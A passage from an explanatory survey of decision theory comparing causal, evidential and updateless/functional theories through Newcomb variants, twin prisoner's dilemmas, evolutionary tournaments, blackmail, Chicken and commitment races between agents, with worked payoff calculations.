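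The argument extends to counterfactual mugging. To find out whether the agent would pay after tails, Omega can simulate telling the agent that the coin landed tails. An agent that hears this may be the real one after tails or a simulation that Omega is running after heads. If these are equally likely, paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, which is also the expected value of a policy of paying, calculated before the coin toss. The CDT agent updates on everything it knows and still pays, because its payment might cause Omega to award the $10,000.

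This changes Nesov's problem in one respect, because his Omega is honest but here would have to tell the simulation that the coin landed tails when it really landed heads. As in Bomb, the argument also fails for a purely selfish agent. It fails too if the agent has any way to tell that it is real, in which case a CDT agent refuses as before.

### Predictors that don't run simulations

Most ways of predicting someone don't involve running a copy of them. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent can hold self-locating beliefs that lead it to the best policy even when no copy is run. In their model, the agent chooses a policy, and "dependants" such as predictors and twins act with probabilities that depend on that policy through a dependence function *F*. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, a perfect Newcomb predictor predicts one-boxing with probability *F*(*p*) = *p*. For the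 predictor who is right 75% of the time, *F*(*p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*.

Their running example is a prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her twin, Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 0 if only Theodora defects and 2 if both do. Theodora has to decide twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she thinks Theodora will cooperate on each awakening with probability

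$$F(p) = \tfrac{1}{6} + 2p^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}p^3$$

This happens to be what Theodora would do if, at each awakening, she simulated Dorothea three times, took a majority vote, and followed it with probability 5/6. Two awakenings make six simulations, so Dorothea could be any of the six or the real Dorothea, and under self-indication she has a 1/7 chance of being the real one. She can then use CDT as usual. If she is real, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2, but if she is a simulation, her vote may lead Theodora to cooperate, which would be worth 3 if Theodora also cooperates on her other awakening.

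The best policy, cooperating about 88% of the time, is ratifiable and has a prior value of roughly 2.19. Always defecting, with a prior value of 2.08, is also ratifiable, because if every other simulation is sure to defect, a single vote can't change the majority and Dorothea sees nothing to gain by cooperating. Cooperating about 36% of the time is ratifiable too, although it is the worst policy available to her, with a prior value of roughly 1.68.

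Cooper and colleagues prove that this method works whenever one can express the dependant's behavior as a response to a fixed number of independent samples of the agent's acts. This condition requires *F* to be a polynomial in the act probabilities that one can write without negative coefficients. When it holds, the ratifiable policies are exactly those where no small shift toward any act would, to first order, raise the prior value, and the best policy is always among them.

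Some simple cases fail this condition. In one, a predictor always presses a button if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between two acts, but never presses it if the agent is certain to do one of them. No number of samples can reproduce this behavior, because a fair coin sometimes gives the same result every time, and the samples then look the same as those from an agent who is certain.

Cooper and colleagues offer two ways around this. The first is to use models with more and more samples, which can make the approximation as close as one likes. This works for any continuous *F*, and some sequence of ratifiable policies in the approximate problems will converge on the best policies of the real problem. The second is to model only the effect of small changes to the policy the agent expects to follow, and to let the number and kind of simulations depend on that policy. This works wherever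 *F* is differentiable (has a well-defined slope).

### Generalised generalised thirding

Their most general method dispenses with simulations. Thirding had already been generalized from Sleeping Beauty to other problems under the name "generalised thirding", so they call the new rule "generalised generalised thirding", or GGT. It assigns each dependant *j* a weight ρ<sub>*j*</sub> and a "transformation", which says how the dependant would act if the agent were in its position and chose a particular act. The weight and the transformation together have to match the way the dependant's behavior responds to small changes in the agent's policy. The probability of being in position *s*, which belongs to dependant *j*, is then

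$$P(s) = \frac{\rho_{j}\,\mathbb{E}[\#(s)]}{\sum_{s'} \rho_{j(s')}\,\mathbb{E}[\#(s')]}$$

where #(*s*) is the number of times that position occurs. With every weight equal to 1, this is ordinary self-indication.

In a second version of the twins' dilemma, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random 20% of the time, and Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability √(0.8*p* + 0.1). The square root rules out an exact simulation model. Cooper and colleagues give Dorothea's own position a weight of 0.8 and each of Theodora's awakenings a weight of 2, so Dorothea has a 1/6 chance of being herself and a 5/6 chance of being Theodora. If she is herself, cooperating costs 2. If she is Theodora, it raises the chance that both awakenings end in cooperation by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. Overall, cooperating gains

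$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.6 - \tfrac{1}{6} \times 2 = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

She therefore always cooperates, which is the best policy, with a prior value of 2.9 compared with 2.1 for always defecting.

The main theorem covers every problem in the model with differentiable dependence functions. A policy is ratifiable for a CDT agent using GGT if and only if, to a first approximation, no small shift toward any act would raise its prior value, so the best policy is always ratifiable. The result also holds for agents with several possible observations. An agent can then give some probability to being a twin whose shoes are a different color from the ones it sees on its own feet. If it could not, CDT would defect against such a twin, since each could tell from its shoes which one it was.

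These probabilities are hard to accept as ordinary beliefs. Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions, so it should treat an accurate prediction of itself as a copy. But their rule allows infinitely many weights for the same problem. With a perfect Newcomb predictor, a weight of 1 gives the agent a 50% chance of being the prediction. A weight of 9 gives it a 90% chance, and its act then shifts the prediction only a ninth as much as with a weight of 1. The agent one-boxes in either case, and nothing in the problem's description determines which probability is correct.

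The agent also needs to know how each dependant responds to its policy to calculate the weights, and with that information it could have worked out the prior value directly. GGT shows that CDT can endorse the best policy, but an agent that didn't already care about prior value would have little reason to adopt these beliefs.

### Where no self-locating belief will do

The theorems assume that an agent and its dependants randomize independently. Suppose an agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if the simulation took neither. If the real agent and the simulation toss separate coins, they choose different boxes half the time, so picking a box at random gains an average of 50 cents. If they share a coin, they always choose the same box and the agent loses its dollar, so it should take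 neither. But a CDT agent that expects to take neither thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3, so it pays for one unless it is certain that it is the simulation.

A similar failure occurs when the predictor's action changes abruptly with the agent's policy. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to the agent, leaving the bottle alone is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. So an agent that drinks with probability *p* expects −100*p*, and the best policy is never to drink. But a CDT agent that expects never to drink is confident that the wine is safe. It therefore drinks, because drinking gains 1 if it is the real agent and makes no difference if it is only the predicted one, since the real agent won't drink.

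Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief can prevent this. They require a reasonable theory to have the agent give some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, think that its act makes the same act by that copy more likely, and give no probability to situations that can't arise under its policy. This agent would stop drinking only if it were certain that it isn't the person holding the bottle, or if it believed that the wine might be poisoned when its own policy rules that out.

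## Games in which agents with a different theory earn more

An agent that might be the predictor's simulation has a reason to take only one box. If the predictor always simulates a follower of one particular decision theory, followers of every other theory know that they aren't the simulation, so they can take both boxes and earn more than agents that can't rule out being the simulation.

### Boxes filled for a simulated TDT agent

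*Problematic Problems for TDT*, which forum member drnickbone posted in 2012, changes how Omega fills the boxes in Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000 as usual. Before the player enters, Omega simulates a TDT agent facing the same problem. It puts $1 million in the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box, and leaves it empty if the agent takes both. Omega explains all this to the player but doesn't reveal what the simulated agent chose.

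A TDT agent reasons as it would in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, treating the simulated choice as tied to its own, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent can infer from this that the opaque box is full, take both boxes, and leave with $1,001,000. An EDT agent can do the same, because once it knows what the TDT agent did, its own choice is no longer evidence about the contents. If the sure amount were just under $1 million instead of $1,000, the CDT and EDT agents would earn almost twice as much as TDT agents.

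Yet the TDT agent cannot do better. If TDT agents took both boxes, the simulated agent would too, and both TDT agents and outsiders would get $1,000.

The story needs a small change because an honest Omega would have to tell the simulated agent about an earlier simulation, and so on without end. Omega can avoid this by saying that either it has already run the simulation or the listener is the simulated agent. A TDT agent can't tell which is true, but a CDT agent knows it isn't the simulated agent because Omega never simulates CDT agents.

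drnickbone asks whether a TDT agent that expected this problem would want to turn itself into a CDT agent. That depends on where the simulation starts. If Omega simulates an agent that still runs TDT when it enters the room, switching beforehand gains $1,000. If the simulation includes the earlier decision about whether to switch, the simulated agent switches too and takes both boxes, and the real one finds only $1,000.

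### Ten boxes

The second problem in the post has ten boxes, one of which holds $1 million. The player may take only one box. Omega has simulated a TDT agent many times and put the money in the box the agent was least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered of those boxes if there was a tie.

If a TDT agent takes box *i* with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, its chance of winning is

$$\min_i p_i \leq \tfrac{1}{10}$$

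because ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't all exceed one tenth. The agent does best by choosing among the boxes with equal probability. Omega then puts the money in box 1, and the TDT agent expects $100,000. An outsider who works this out takes box 1 and gets the whole million. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent's chance would be one in a thousand, and the outsider would still always win.

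Outsiders owe this advantage to the rule for ties. If Omega picked at random among tied boxes, nobody could do better than 10%.

Omega could simulate followers of any other theory in the same way. Those followers would win at most 10% of the time, and anyone else who can work out their probabilities would always win. The first problem is less general because a simulated CDT agent takes both boxes, which leaves the opaque box empty for everyone. CDT agents then get $1,000, and nobody can get more.

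Some participants looked for ways TDT agents could tell themselves apart. Suppose two TDT programs differ only in a comment that labels one "Alice" and the other "Bob", and Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. Alice has to take one box, but Bob can safely take both because it can see that the simulated code isn't its own. An updateless agent can do this too, with a policy of taking both boxes only when the simulated code differs from its own. The simulated program always sees its own code, so it takes one box and Omega still fills that box.

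drnickbone worries that programs which treat a comment as a real difference will also defect against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. The reply is that Alice and Bob are in matching positions there, since each faces a program identical to itself except for the label. In the box problem, Alice's choice affects what Bob gets, but Bob's choice has no effect on Alice. The trick still has limits. Omega can aim a problem at Bob's exact code, or say only that it simulated some TDT program, in which case Bob can't rule out being that program.

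### What counts as a fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory can do best in every setting, since a mind reader might give $1 million to everyone who follows EDT, or a predictor might reward people who always choose the alphabetically first option. They claim only that FDT seems to do better than CDT and EDT in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behavior in the problem at hand. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds to a forecast of what the agent will do, regardless of how the agent decides.

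In the simplest unfair case in *Problematic Problems for TDT*, Omega leaves the opaque box empty whenever the player runs TDT. But drnickbone considers the other two problems at least as fair as Newcomb's, because the reward depends only on which boxes the player takes and Omega never examines the player.

The disagreement is over what it means for an outcome to depend on an agent's behavior. In the first problem, the opaque box is full for every player, so in physical terms all players have the same options and those who take both boxes earn the most. If "depends" has the meaning it has in FDT, a TDT agent's choice also determines what the simulated agent did, and its options are worse:

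| Player | Takes one box | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the contents held fixed | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| TDT agent, with the simulated choice varying too | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Outsider, with the simulated choice varying only for TDT agents | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

On FDT's reading, the problem is unfair because two players who make the same choice would face different consequences. But on the causal reading, Newcomb's problem is unfair. *On Functional Decision Theory* points out that causal decision theorists will say the payoff in Newcomb's problem depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz adds that EDT will often do better than FDT on an evidential reading, and concludes that the fairness condition works only on a peculiar reading tailored to FDT.

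Suppose every agent's payoff is the same function *U*(π) of its policy. This almost guarantees that no agent can expect more than an updateless agent, which chooses the policy that maximizes *U*. Similarly, if the contents of the boxes in Newcomb's problem are fixed and identical for everyone, nobody can do better than an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and knows what the boxes contain. Each theory is unbeatable where payoffs depend on choices in the way that the theory assumes, so we can't use either result to decide which assumption is right.

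Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they haven't defined fairness precisely. Their example is a game that punishes anyone who takes the same action as a copy of a certain FDT agent. That FDT agent always loses, while CDT and EDT agents might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think one should instead compare the FDT agent's result with a CDT agent's result in a game that punishes acting like the CDT agent, but they don't know how to find such a counterpart for every problem, or whether one always exists.

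A variant from the discussion of *Problematic Problems for TDT* doesn't single out TDT. Omega tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. The payoff to followers of either theory depends on what both groups do:

| | Other group takes one box | Other group takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Own group takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
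| Own group takes both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

TDT agents take one box and average $500,000. CDT agents take both and average $501,000. But taking one box is worth $499,000 more to a group whatever the other group does. TDT agents couldn't have earned more, since taking both would have left them with $1,000, whereas CDT agents would have earned $1,000,000 if they had all taken one box. (A causal decision theorist will reply that no single CDT agent in the room can change what Omega simulated.)

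One commenter distinguishes winning as much as possible from winning the most out of all possible agents. If Omega gave every CDT agent a billion dollars for turning up to Newcomb's problem, a TDT agent should still leave with $1,000,000 rather than $1,000. In drnickbone's first problem, a TDT agent can avoid earning less than outsiders only by taking both boxes. That would cost it $999,000 to close a gap of $1,000, which makes sense only if it cares a great deal about its rank.

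The comparison with rivals shows that agents can't choose a theory just by asking whose followers earn the most. They also need to know which kinds of problem they are likely to face. A predictor that always simulates the same theory is harder to imagine than one that studies the person in front of it, which is familiar from ordinary life. But Omega could also draw the simulated agent at random from a population. If more than 0.1% of that population runs TDT and everyone else takes both boxes, TDT agents do best by taking only one, and everyone else earns $1,000 more than they do.

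### Procreation

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a case without predictors or simulations. A man who knows that having children would make him miserable is deciding whether to have any. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. A CDT agent in his place remains childless and has a much better life.

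Schwarz gives no figures, so suppose that a childless life is worth 100, a life with children 60 and never existing 0, and that the man has a 50% chance of not existing if FDT recommends against children. To an FDT agent, having children is worth 60 and not having them is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so he has them and gets 60. A CDT agent takes his own existence as given, so he has no children and gets 100.

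The man's existence corresponds to the full box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, since he can see that he already has the benefit. An updating FDT agent would therefore stay childless too. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, the father didn't try to predict his son. Their decisions are linked only because both men follow FDT. Schwarz objects that the theory makes an agent answerable for what FDT recommends in general as well as for his own dispositions.

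Replies to Schwarz repeat the dispute about fairness. One commenter says that the two sons have different problems, because staying childless gives the CDT son a good life but might mean that the FDT son never exists. The comparison changes if each son has a father who shares his theory. In a CDT family, the father stays childless and there is no son, so on the figures above the FDT son gets 60 and the CDT son gets 0. A CDT son gets 100 only if his father followed a different theory or had children for some other reason.

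Another commenter argues that the story contradicts itself. Unlike the son's, the father's existence didn't depend on his own choice, so FDT would have recommended that he not have children. If his existence did depend on it, through his own father's choice, the same question arises for the grandfather, and eventually the story reaches an ancestor who had no reason to accept a miserable life. Schwarz answers that the man needs only some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT handle the case without paradox. This reply keeps the case coherent, but it makes FDT's recommendation depend on how likely the man thinks the link between his choice and his existence is. At 30% instead of 50%, staying childless would be worth 70, and even an FDT agent would stay childless.

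### A few defectors that nobody can recognize

Defenders of FDT and related theories sometimes argue that an agent loses nothing by switching to them from CDT. Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* reports an objection from Wei Dai. Ninety-nine agents that follow logical decision theory (LDT, a collective name for TDT, UDT and FDT) and one CDT agent each play the prisoner's dilemma once against every other agent. The LDT agents cooperate because defecting would mean that they all defect against one another. The CDT agent's choice isn't tied to theirs, so it defects and earns more than they do.

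Dai also describes a large population that consists mostly of TDT or UDT agents, with a few CDT agents that nobody can identify. Pairs meet at random and play once. Let *d* be the proportion of defectors. With the same payoffs as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 5 and 0 if only one defects), the averages are

$$\text{cooperators: } 3(1-d), \qquad \text{defectors: } 5(1-d) + d = 5 - 4d$$

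When a fraction *d* of the population defects, cooperators average 3(1 − *d*) and defectors average 2 − *d* more. If 10% defect, for example, cooperators average 2.7 and defectors average 4.6. Defectors earn more in any mixture. But if the cooperators all defected too, everyone would get 1, so the cooperators are better off cooperating as a group as long as fewer than two thirds of the population defects.

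The cooperators therefore earn less than the CDT agents without making a mistake. If a CDT agent could change only its own theory, converting to UDT would reduce its average from 4.6 to about 2.7. Many arguments for updateless theories start from the fact that CDT agents would often want to become more like UDT agents, but here they wouldn't. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai suggests that it may have been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance, when the main lesson of this work is that decision theory is harder than anyone had realized.

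Is the advantage due to CDT itself? A reply to Dai says that it comes from belonging to a small group whose choices aren't tied to the majority's. Suppose everyone runs UDT but 10% carry a mark that only they can see. Those with the mark could defect against the rest and average 4.6, just as the CDT agents do. Whether they would do so depends on when they learn about the mark. Before learning whether it has one, each agent values a policy of defecting if marked at

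$$0.1 \times 4.6 + 0.9 \times 2.7 = 2.89$$

Cooperating is worth 3 in either case. A UDT agent therefore cooperates if it discovers its mark later, giving up 1.6, but defects if its prior already included the mark. An agent that cares only about its own payoff and updates on the mark would defect in both cases.

The reply doesn't make the two theories symmetrical. If UDT agents are a small minority among CDT agents, they can't exploit the majority, because the majority already defects. The UDT agents also defect, so everyone gets a payoff of 1.

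Another participant thinks the CDT agent is lucky in a familiar way. A player does well when others mistakenly believe his choice is tied to theirs, just as a cheat does well when he knows he won't be caught and everyone else thinks they would be. But nobody in Dai's population has a false belief. Each cooperator knows that one opponent in ten will defect and correctly judges that cooperating is still worthwhile.

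The CDT agents' lead, however, depends on UDT agents often failing to recognize them. Suppose a UDT agent recognizes a CDT opponent with probability *s*, defects when it does, and never mistakes another UDT agent for a CDT agent. UDT agents then average 2.7 + 0.1*s* and CDT agents average 4.6 − 3.6*s*, so the CDT agents lose their lead once *s* exceeds about 51%. With perfect recognition, UDT agents average 2.8 and CDT agents get 1.

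### When payoffs decide who reproduces

Earning less than a rival can matter even to an agent that doesn't care about rank, if the rival's success changes the population. Suppose each agent in Dai's population plays once, has a number of children equal to its payoff, and then dies. Children inherit their parent's theory, and each agent's only goal is to have as many children of its own as possible.

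| Generation | Share of CDT agents | Children per UDT agent | Children per CDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.70 | 4.60 |
| 2 | 16% | 2.52 | 4.36 |
| 3 | 25% | 2.26 | 4.01 |
| 4 | 37% | 1.90 | 3.53 |
| 5 | 52% | 1.44 | 2.92 |
| 6 | 69% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By the sixth generation, defectors make up more than two thirds of the population, so the UDT agents stop cooperating. Everyone then has one child, so the UDT agents' share stays at 31%.

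By then, each of the original UDT agents has about 42 descendants and each of the CDT agents has about 830. If the UDT agents had defected from the start, they would have had one descendant each. Cooperating was much better for them if the number of descendants is what matters and there is room for everybody. If the world can hold only a fixed number of agents, their share matters instead. It falls from 90% to 31%, whereas defecting from the start would have kept it at 90%.

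TDT agents might also defect to discourage anyone from introducing CDT agents. This could deter a programmer who is deciding which kind of agent to enter in a tournament, but it can't stop CDT agents from arising by random mutation, since mutations occur regardless of how TDT agents would respond.

In a three-player puzzle, everyone can read everyone else's source code, so defectors can't gain by hiding, as they might have in the earlier games. Omega repeatedly picks three agents at random from a large population. An agent that cooperates gives each of the other two players 3 children and gets none from its own move. An agent that defects gives itself 2 children. Each agent cares only about its own direct children and remembers nothing from earlier games.

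A TDT agent cooperates whenever at least one of the others also runs TDT. With one TDT partner and one defector, for example, the two TDT agents get 3 children each by cooperating and 2 each by defecting. The defector gets 2 from its own move and 6 from theirs:

| Group of three | Each TDT agent | Each defector |
|---|---|---|
| Three TDT agents | 6 | |
| Two TDT agents, one defector | 3 | 8 |
| One TDT agent, two defectors | 2 | 2 |
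| Three defectors | | 2 |

If a proportion *x* of the population runs TDT, the average numbers of children are

$$\text{TDT: } 6x + 2(1-x)^2, \qquad \text{defectors: } 2 + 6x^2$$

If *x* is the fraction of the population running TDT, TDT agents average 2*x*(1 − 2*x*) more children than defectors. They therefore have more children than defectors when *x* is below one half and fewer when it is above, so the population settles at half and half. Everyone then averages 3.5 children, compared with 6 if all ran TDT. The split depends on the payoffs. If defecting gives oneself 200 and cooperating gives each of the others 201, defectors end up outnumbering TDT agents by 100 to 1.

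A simpler program, the "CliqueBot", does even better. It cooperates only if both other players are CliqueBots, and otherwise defects. CliqueBots do as well as defectors in mixed groups and get 6 children each in groups made up only of CliqueBots. In a population that is half TDT agents and half CliqueBots, TDT agents average 3.5 children and CliqueBots average 4.5. CliqueBots eventually take over any population that starts with a mix of CliqueBots, TDT agents and defectors.

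The proposed solution is that the TDT agents achieved their own goal, which was to have as many direct children as possible. A TDT agent in a group with another TDT agent and a defector has 3 children if it cooperates and 2 if it doesn't. The agents weren't trying to increase their share of the population, so that share is the wrong measure of their success. If they cared about all their descendants, they would refuse to let defectors benefit from their cooperation, even if that meant having one fewer child now. They would then behave much like CliqueBots, except that they could also cooperate in a group with another TDT agent and a program that always cooperates, which would give them an advantage for as long as such programs survived.

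This answers the charge that TDT agents choose badly by their own standards, but it doesn't mean that they would win every contest with the right goal. For example, there could be two kinds of CliqueBot, each cooperating only with its own kind. Either kind can dominate a population in which it is already common, and no single strategy can displace both.

Schwarz grants in *On Functional Decision Theory* that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lives if they followed FDT, but he thinks evolution could produce the same benefits by changing what agents care about. A CDT agent that values its twin's payoff as much as its own will cooperate with that twin. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it adds the two payoffs, so if the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 5, and if the twin defects, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 2. A critic replies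 that this blurs the line between an agent's goals and its way of pursuing them, and that we need that line to compare decision theories at all.

Caring about others also gives no protection against selfish defectors. In Dai's population, CDT agents with these values would average 2.7 like the other cooperators, and they would keep cooperating after two thirds of the population had begun to defect. The selfish UDT agents stop cooperating at that point and survive. The caring CDT agents' share of the population would keep shrinking until almost none were left, unless they could recognize one another or met more often than by chance.

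## Chicken and threats: committing before learning what the other will do

Unlike the defectors in Dai's population, who profit because nobody can recognize them, an agent that never gives in to threats profits only if others recognize it. An updating agent gives in once a threat has arrived, because giving in is then less harmful to it than refusing, and anyone who can predict this has a reason to threaten it. An updateless agent can have a policy of refusing, but the other side can have a policy too.

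### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

*On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which Stormy has discovered Donald's indiscretion. If she demands hush money and he refuses, he exposes her as a blackmailer and his secret comes out, so both suffer. Once she has made the demand, he does better to pay. Stormy can foresee this, so she demands the money. If she expected him to refuse, she would leave him alone.

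In XOR blackmail, refusing to pay does no damage, but here it does. Suppose the hush money is $1,000 and exposure would cost Donald the equivalent of $50,000. Stormy threatens him only if she expects him to pay, and she misjudges him with probability *e*, whatever his policy is. The prior values are

$$V(\text{refuse}) = -50{,}000\,e, \qquad V(\text{pay}) = -1{,}000\,(1-e)$$

If Stormy is right 99% of the time, refusing costs an average of $500 and paying costs $990. Before any demand arrives, refusing has the higher expected value as long as she is wrong less than about 2% of the time. But a refuser who receives the demand anyway loses $50,000, when he could have paid $1,000.

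Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse at that point. In his starkest version, the victim can escape ruin by paying $1 and knows he will never face such a situation again. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible. Schwarz objects: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. An updateless agent would often pay such a small sum too. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, refusing has the higher prior value only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million cases. If the blackmailer is more accurate than that, the dispute is the same as in Bomb.

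Changing what an agent cares about, as Schwarz suggested for the twins, would protect Donald too. If Donald follows CDT but is proud enough to prefer that both he and Stormy suffer rather than give in, he refuses even after she makes her demand, and he loses nothing by his own standards. His pride deters Stormy only if she knows about it beforehand.

Refusing deters only people who would lose by carrying out what they threaten. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit calls a stated intention a "threat" if carrying it out would be worse for both parties, and a "warning" if it would be worse only for the person who receives it. If Stormy could sell the story to a newspaper at a profit, Donald's policy of refusing would not deter her.

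Parfit also describes a man enslaved on a desert island by someone who threatens to blow them both up unless he obeys. The man makes himself someone who always ignores threats, and since his master can tell, this ends his slavery. Then the master forgets for a moment and demands a coconut under the same threat. The man refuses, and both die. Parfit holds that the man was right to change himself but that his refusal was still irrational. He takes the same view of the stranded traveler who pays the driver.

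### A game with no safe best response

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can yield or keep going. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first:

| | Other yields | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Go straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In Chicken, a driver does best to go straight if the other will yield, and to yield if the other will go straight. An agent that always responds best to what it learns will never crash if it learns in time. But an opponent who knows this can throw her steering wheel out of the window where the agent can see it. The agent then yields and loses 1, and she gains 1.

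The agent could throw out its own wheel first. Let *h* be the prior probability that the opponent has already committed to going straight. Suppose that an opponent who hasn't committed will yield, and that an agent that waits also yields. Then

$$V(\text{commit}) = (1-h) - 10h = 1 - 11h, \qquad V(\text{wait}) = -h$$

The agent commits if *h* is below 10%. If two drivers each put *h* at 5%, each expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting. Both therefore commit, and each loses 10 in the crash. If both had waited, neither would have lost anything.

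The drivers calculated correctly but gave a probability of only 5% to something that was happening. Copies that treated their choices as linked would both wait, just as they cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents crash this way only if they reason alike but treat each other's choices as independent.

Accurate beliefs limit the damage but don't prevent it. If everyone knows what fraction of drivers commit, committing is better than waiting until that fraction reaches 10%. At that point, drivers who commit and drivers who wait both average −0.1, and one meeting in a hundred ends in a crash. Drivers go straight equally often in the standard equilibrium of Chicken without commitments, so the chance to commit only moves the same contest earlier. If the payoff from a crash is −*C*, the agent commits when *h* is below 1/*C*. With a crash payoff of −100, it would need to be more than 99%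 sure that the opponent hadn't committed.

A bolder agent might go straight unless it sees that the opponent has committed. If *h* stayed at 5%, this policy would be worth 1 − 2*h* = 0.9, twice as much as committing. However, opponents who can predict the agent will see that a commitment makes it yield. Let *k* be the fraction of opponents who commit only for that reason. The bolder policy is then worth 1 − 2(*h* + *k*), and committing is better if *k* exceeds 4.5*h*, or 22.5% when *h* is 5%. As with the transparent boxes, the agent's policy affects what it sees, because more opponents will commit if the agent yields to commitments.

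### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) extends the drivers' predicament to all agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to threats they believe. Each wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to, though as a group they would do better to learn more first.

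An agent that works out what another agent will do has learned of that agent's commitment, even if the two have never met, so "before" doesn't refer to clock time. Thinking carefully about an opponent can therefore put an agent in the position of the driver who sees the missing steering wheel, which gives each agent a reason to commit after very little thought. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, based on whatever one believes at that moment. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

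Agents that only want to defend themselves can run into the same problem. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies, but they define bullying differently. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

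Suppose A and B can divide a find only if they agree. B could have 100 and A nothing, and each unit B gives up is worth 2 to A, until A has 100 and B has 50. The Nash solution gives A 100 and B 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 66.7. If A insists on the Nash solution and B on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each regards the other as a bully and is committed to fighting.

One commenter objects that a commitment achieves nothing unless the opponent learns of it. If one driver wears a blindfold, the other has no reason to throw out the steering wheel, because the blindfolded driver won't see it. Kokotajlo answers that wearing a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, since the driver will now act on his prior whatever the other car does. If his prior leads him to go straight and the other driver has committed to going straight, they crash.

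In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* similarly proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) avoid simulating the other side until it has committed. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the proposal, but still thinks it might keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

Another suggestion is to attach exceptions to a commitment, so that it lapses against certain kinds of opponent. Kokotajlo replies that somebody still has to choose the exceptions. While thinking about them, the agent may realize that a certain opponent would threaten it no matter what it did, and make an exception for that opponent, which amounts to giving in.

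### Does an updateless agent have to avoid information?

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that this conflict has no general solution, because no rule about which information to respond to is right for every prior. An agent that lets its act depend on a piece of information can respond better to the facts, but anyone who can predict the response gains some power over it. In Chicken, an agent that responds to commitments avoids crashes but encourages opponents to commit. Which effect is larger depends on probabilities such as *h* and *k*.

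Soto argues that an opponent could still exploit an agent that learned everything first and then decided what to use, because that decision would depend on everything the agent had learned. A driver who notices that the other car has no steering wheel, and only then asks whether to take this into account, will decide that he should, because yielding saves him 9. If what he learned makes no difference to his decision, he is being updateless. Some theories update only on certain information, such as the results of calculations, and open-minded updatelessness allows for possibilities that the agent hadn't thought of. Soto thinks that such theories occupy different positions on the trade-off but don't remove it.

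Soto originally portrayed updateless agents as scared to learn more. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognize this description. In his view, an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because learning something new can't make it reject its earlier self's plan. The only exception he allows is when someone punishes the agent specifically for having learned something, and he thinks the punisher should lose by doing so.

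Soto agreed that an updateless agent can safely look at anything, and said that his talk of fear had been something of a caricature. He objects to how the agent decides in advance which acts will depend on which information. It has to decide this using its prior, which may be wrong, and two agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

The drivers who each put *h* at 5% illustrate his answer. They could watch each other all the way and still crash, because neither acts on what he sees. Looking does them no harm, since they would also crash blindfolded. An updating driver who still has his steering wheel will yield if the other driver has committed, and lose 1 instead of 10.

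Yudkowsky's description also fits best when the agent has already settled on a policy. While an agent is still working one out, what it learns about others can change its mind. Kokotajlo's race happens during this stage, so an agent can have a reason to stop thinking early even if information won't hurt it once it has finished.

Soto doubts that most superintelligent AI systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or that they could coordinate from the start without commitment races. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to achieve this coordination. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing.

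### Yielding just often enough

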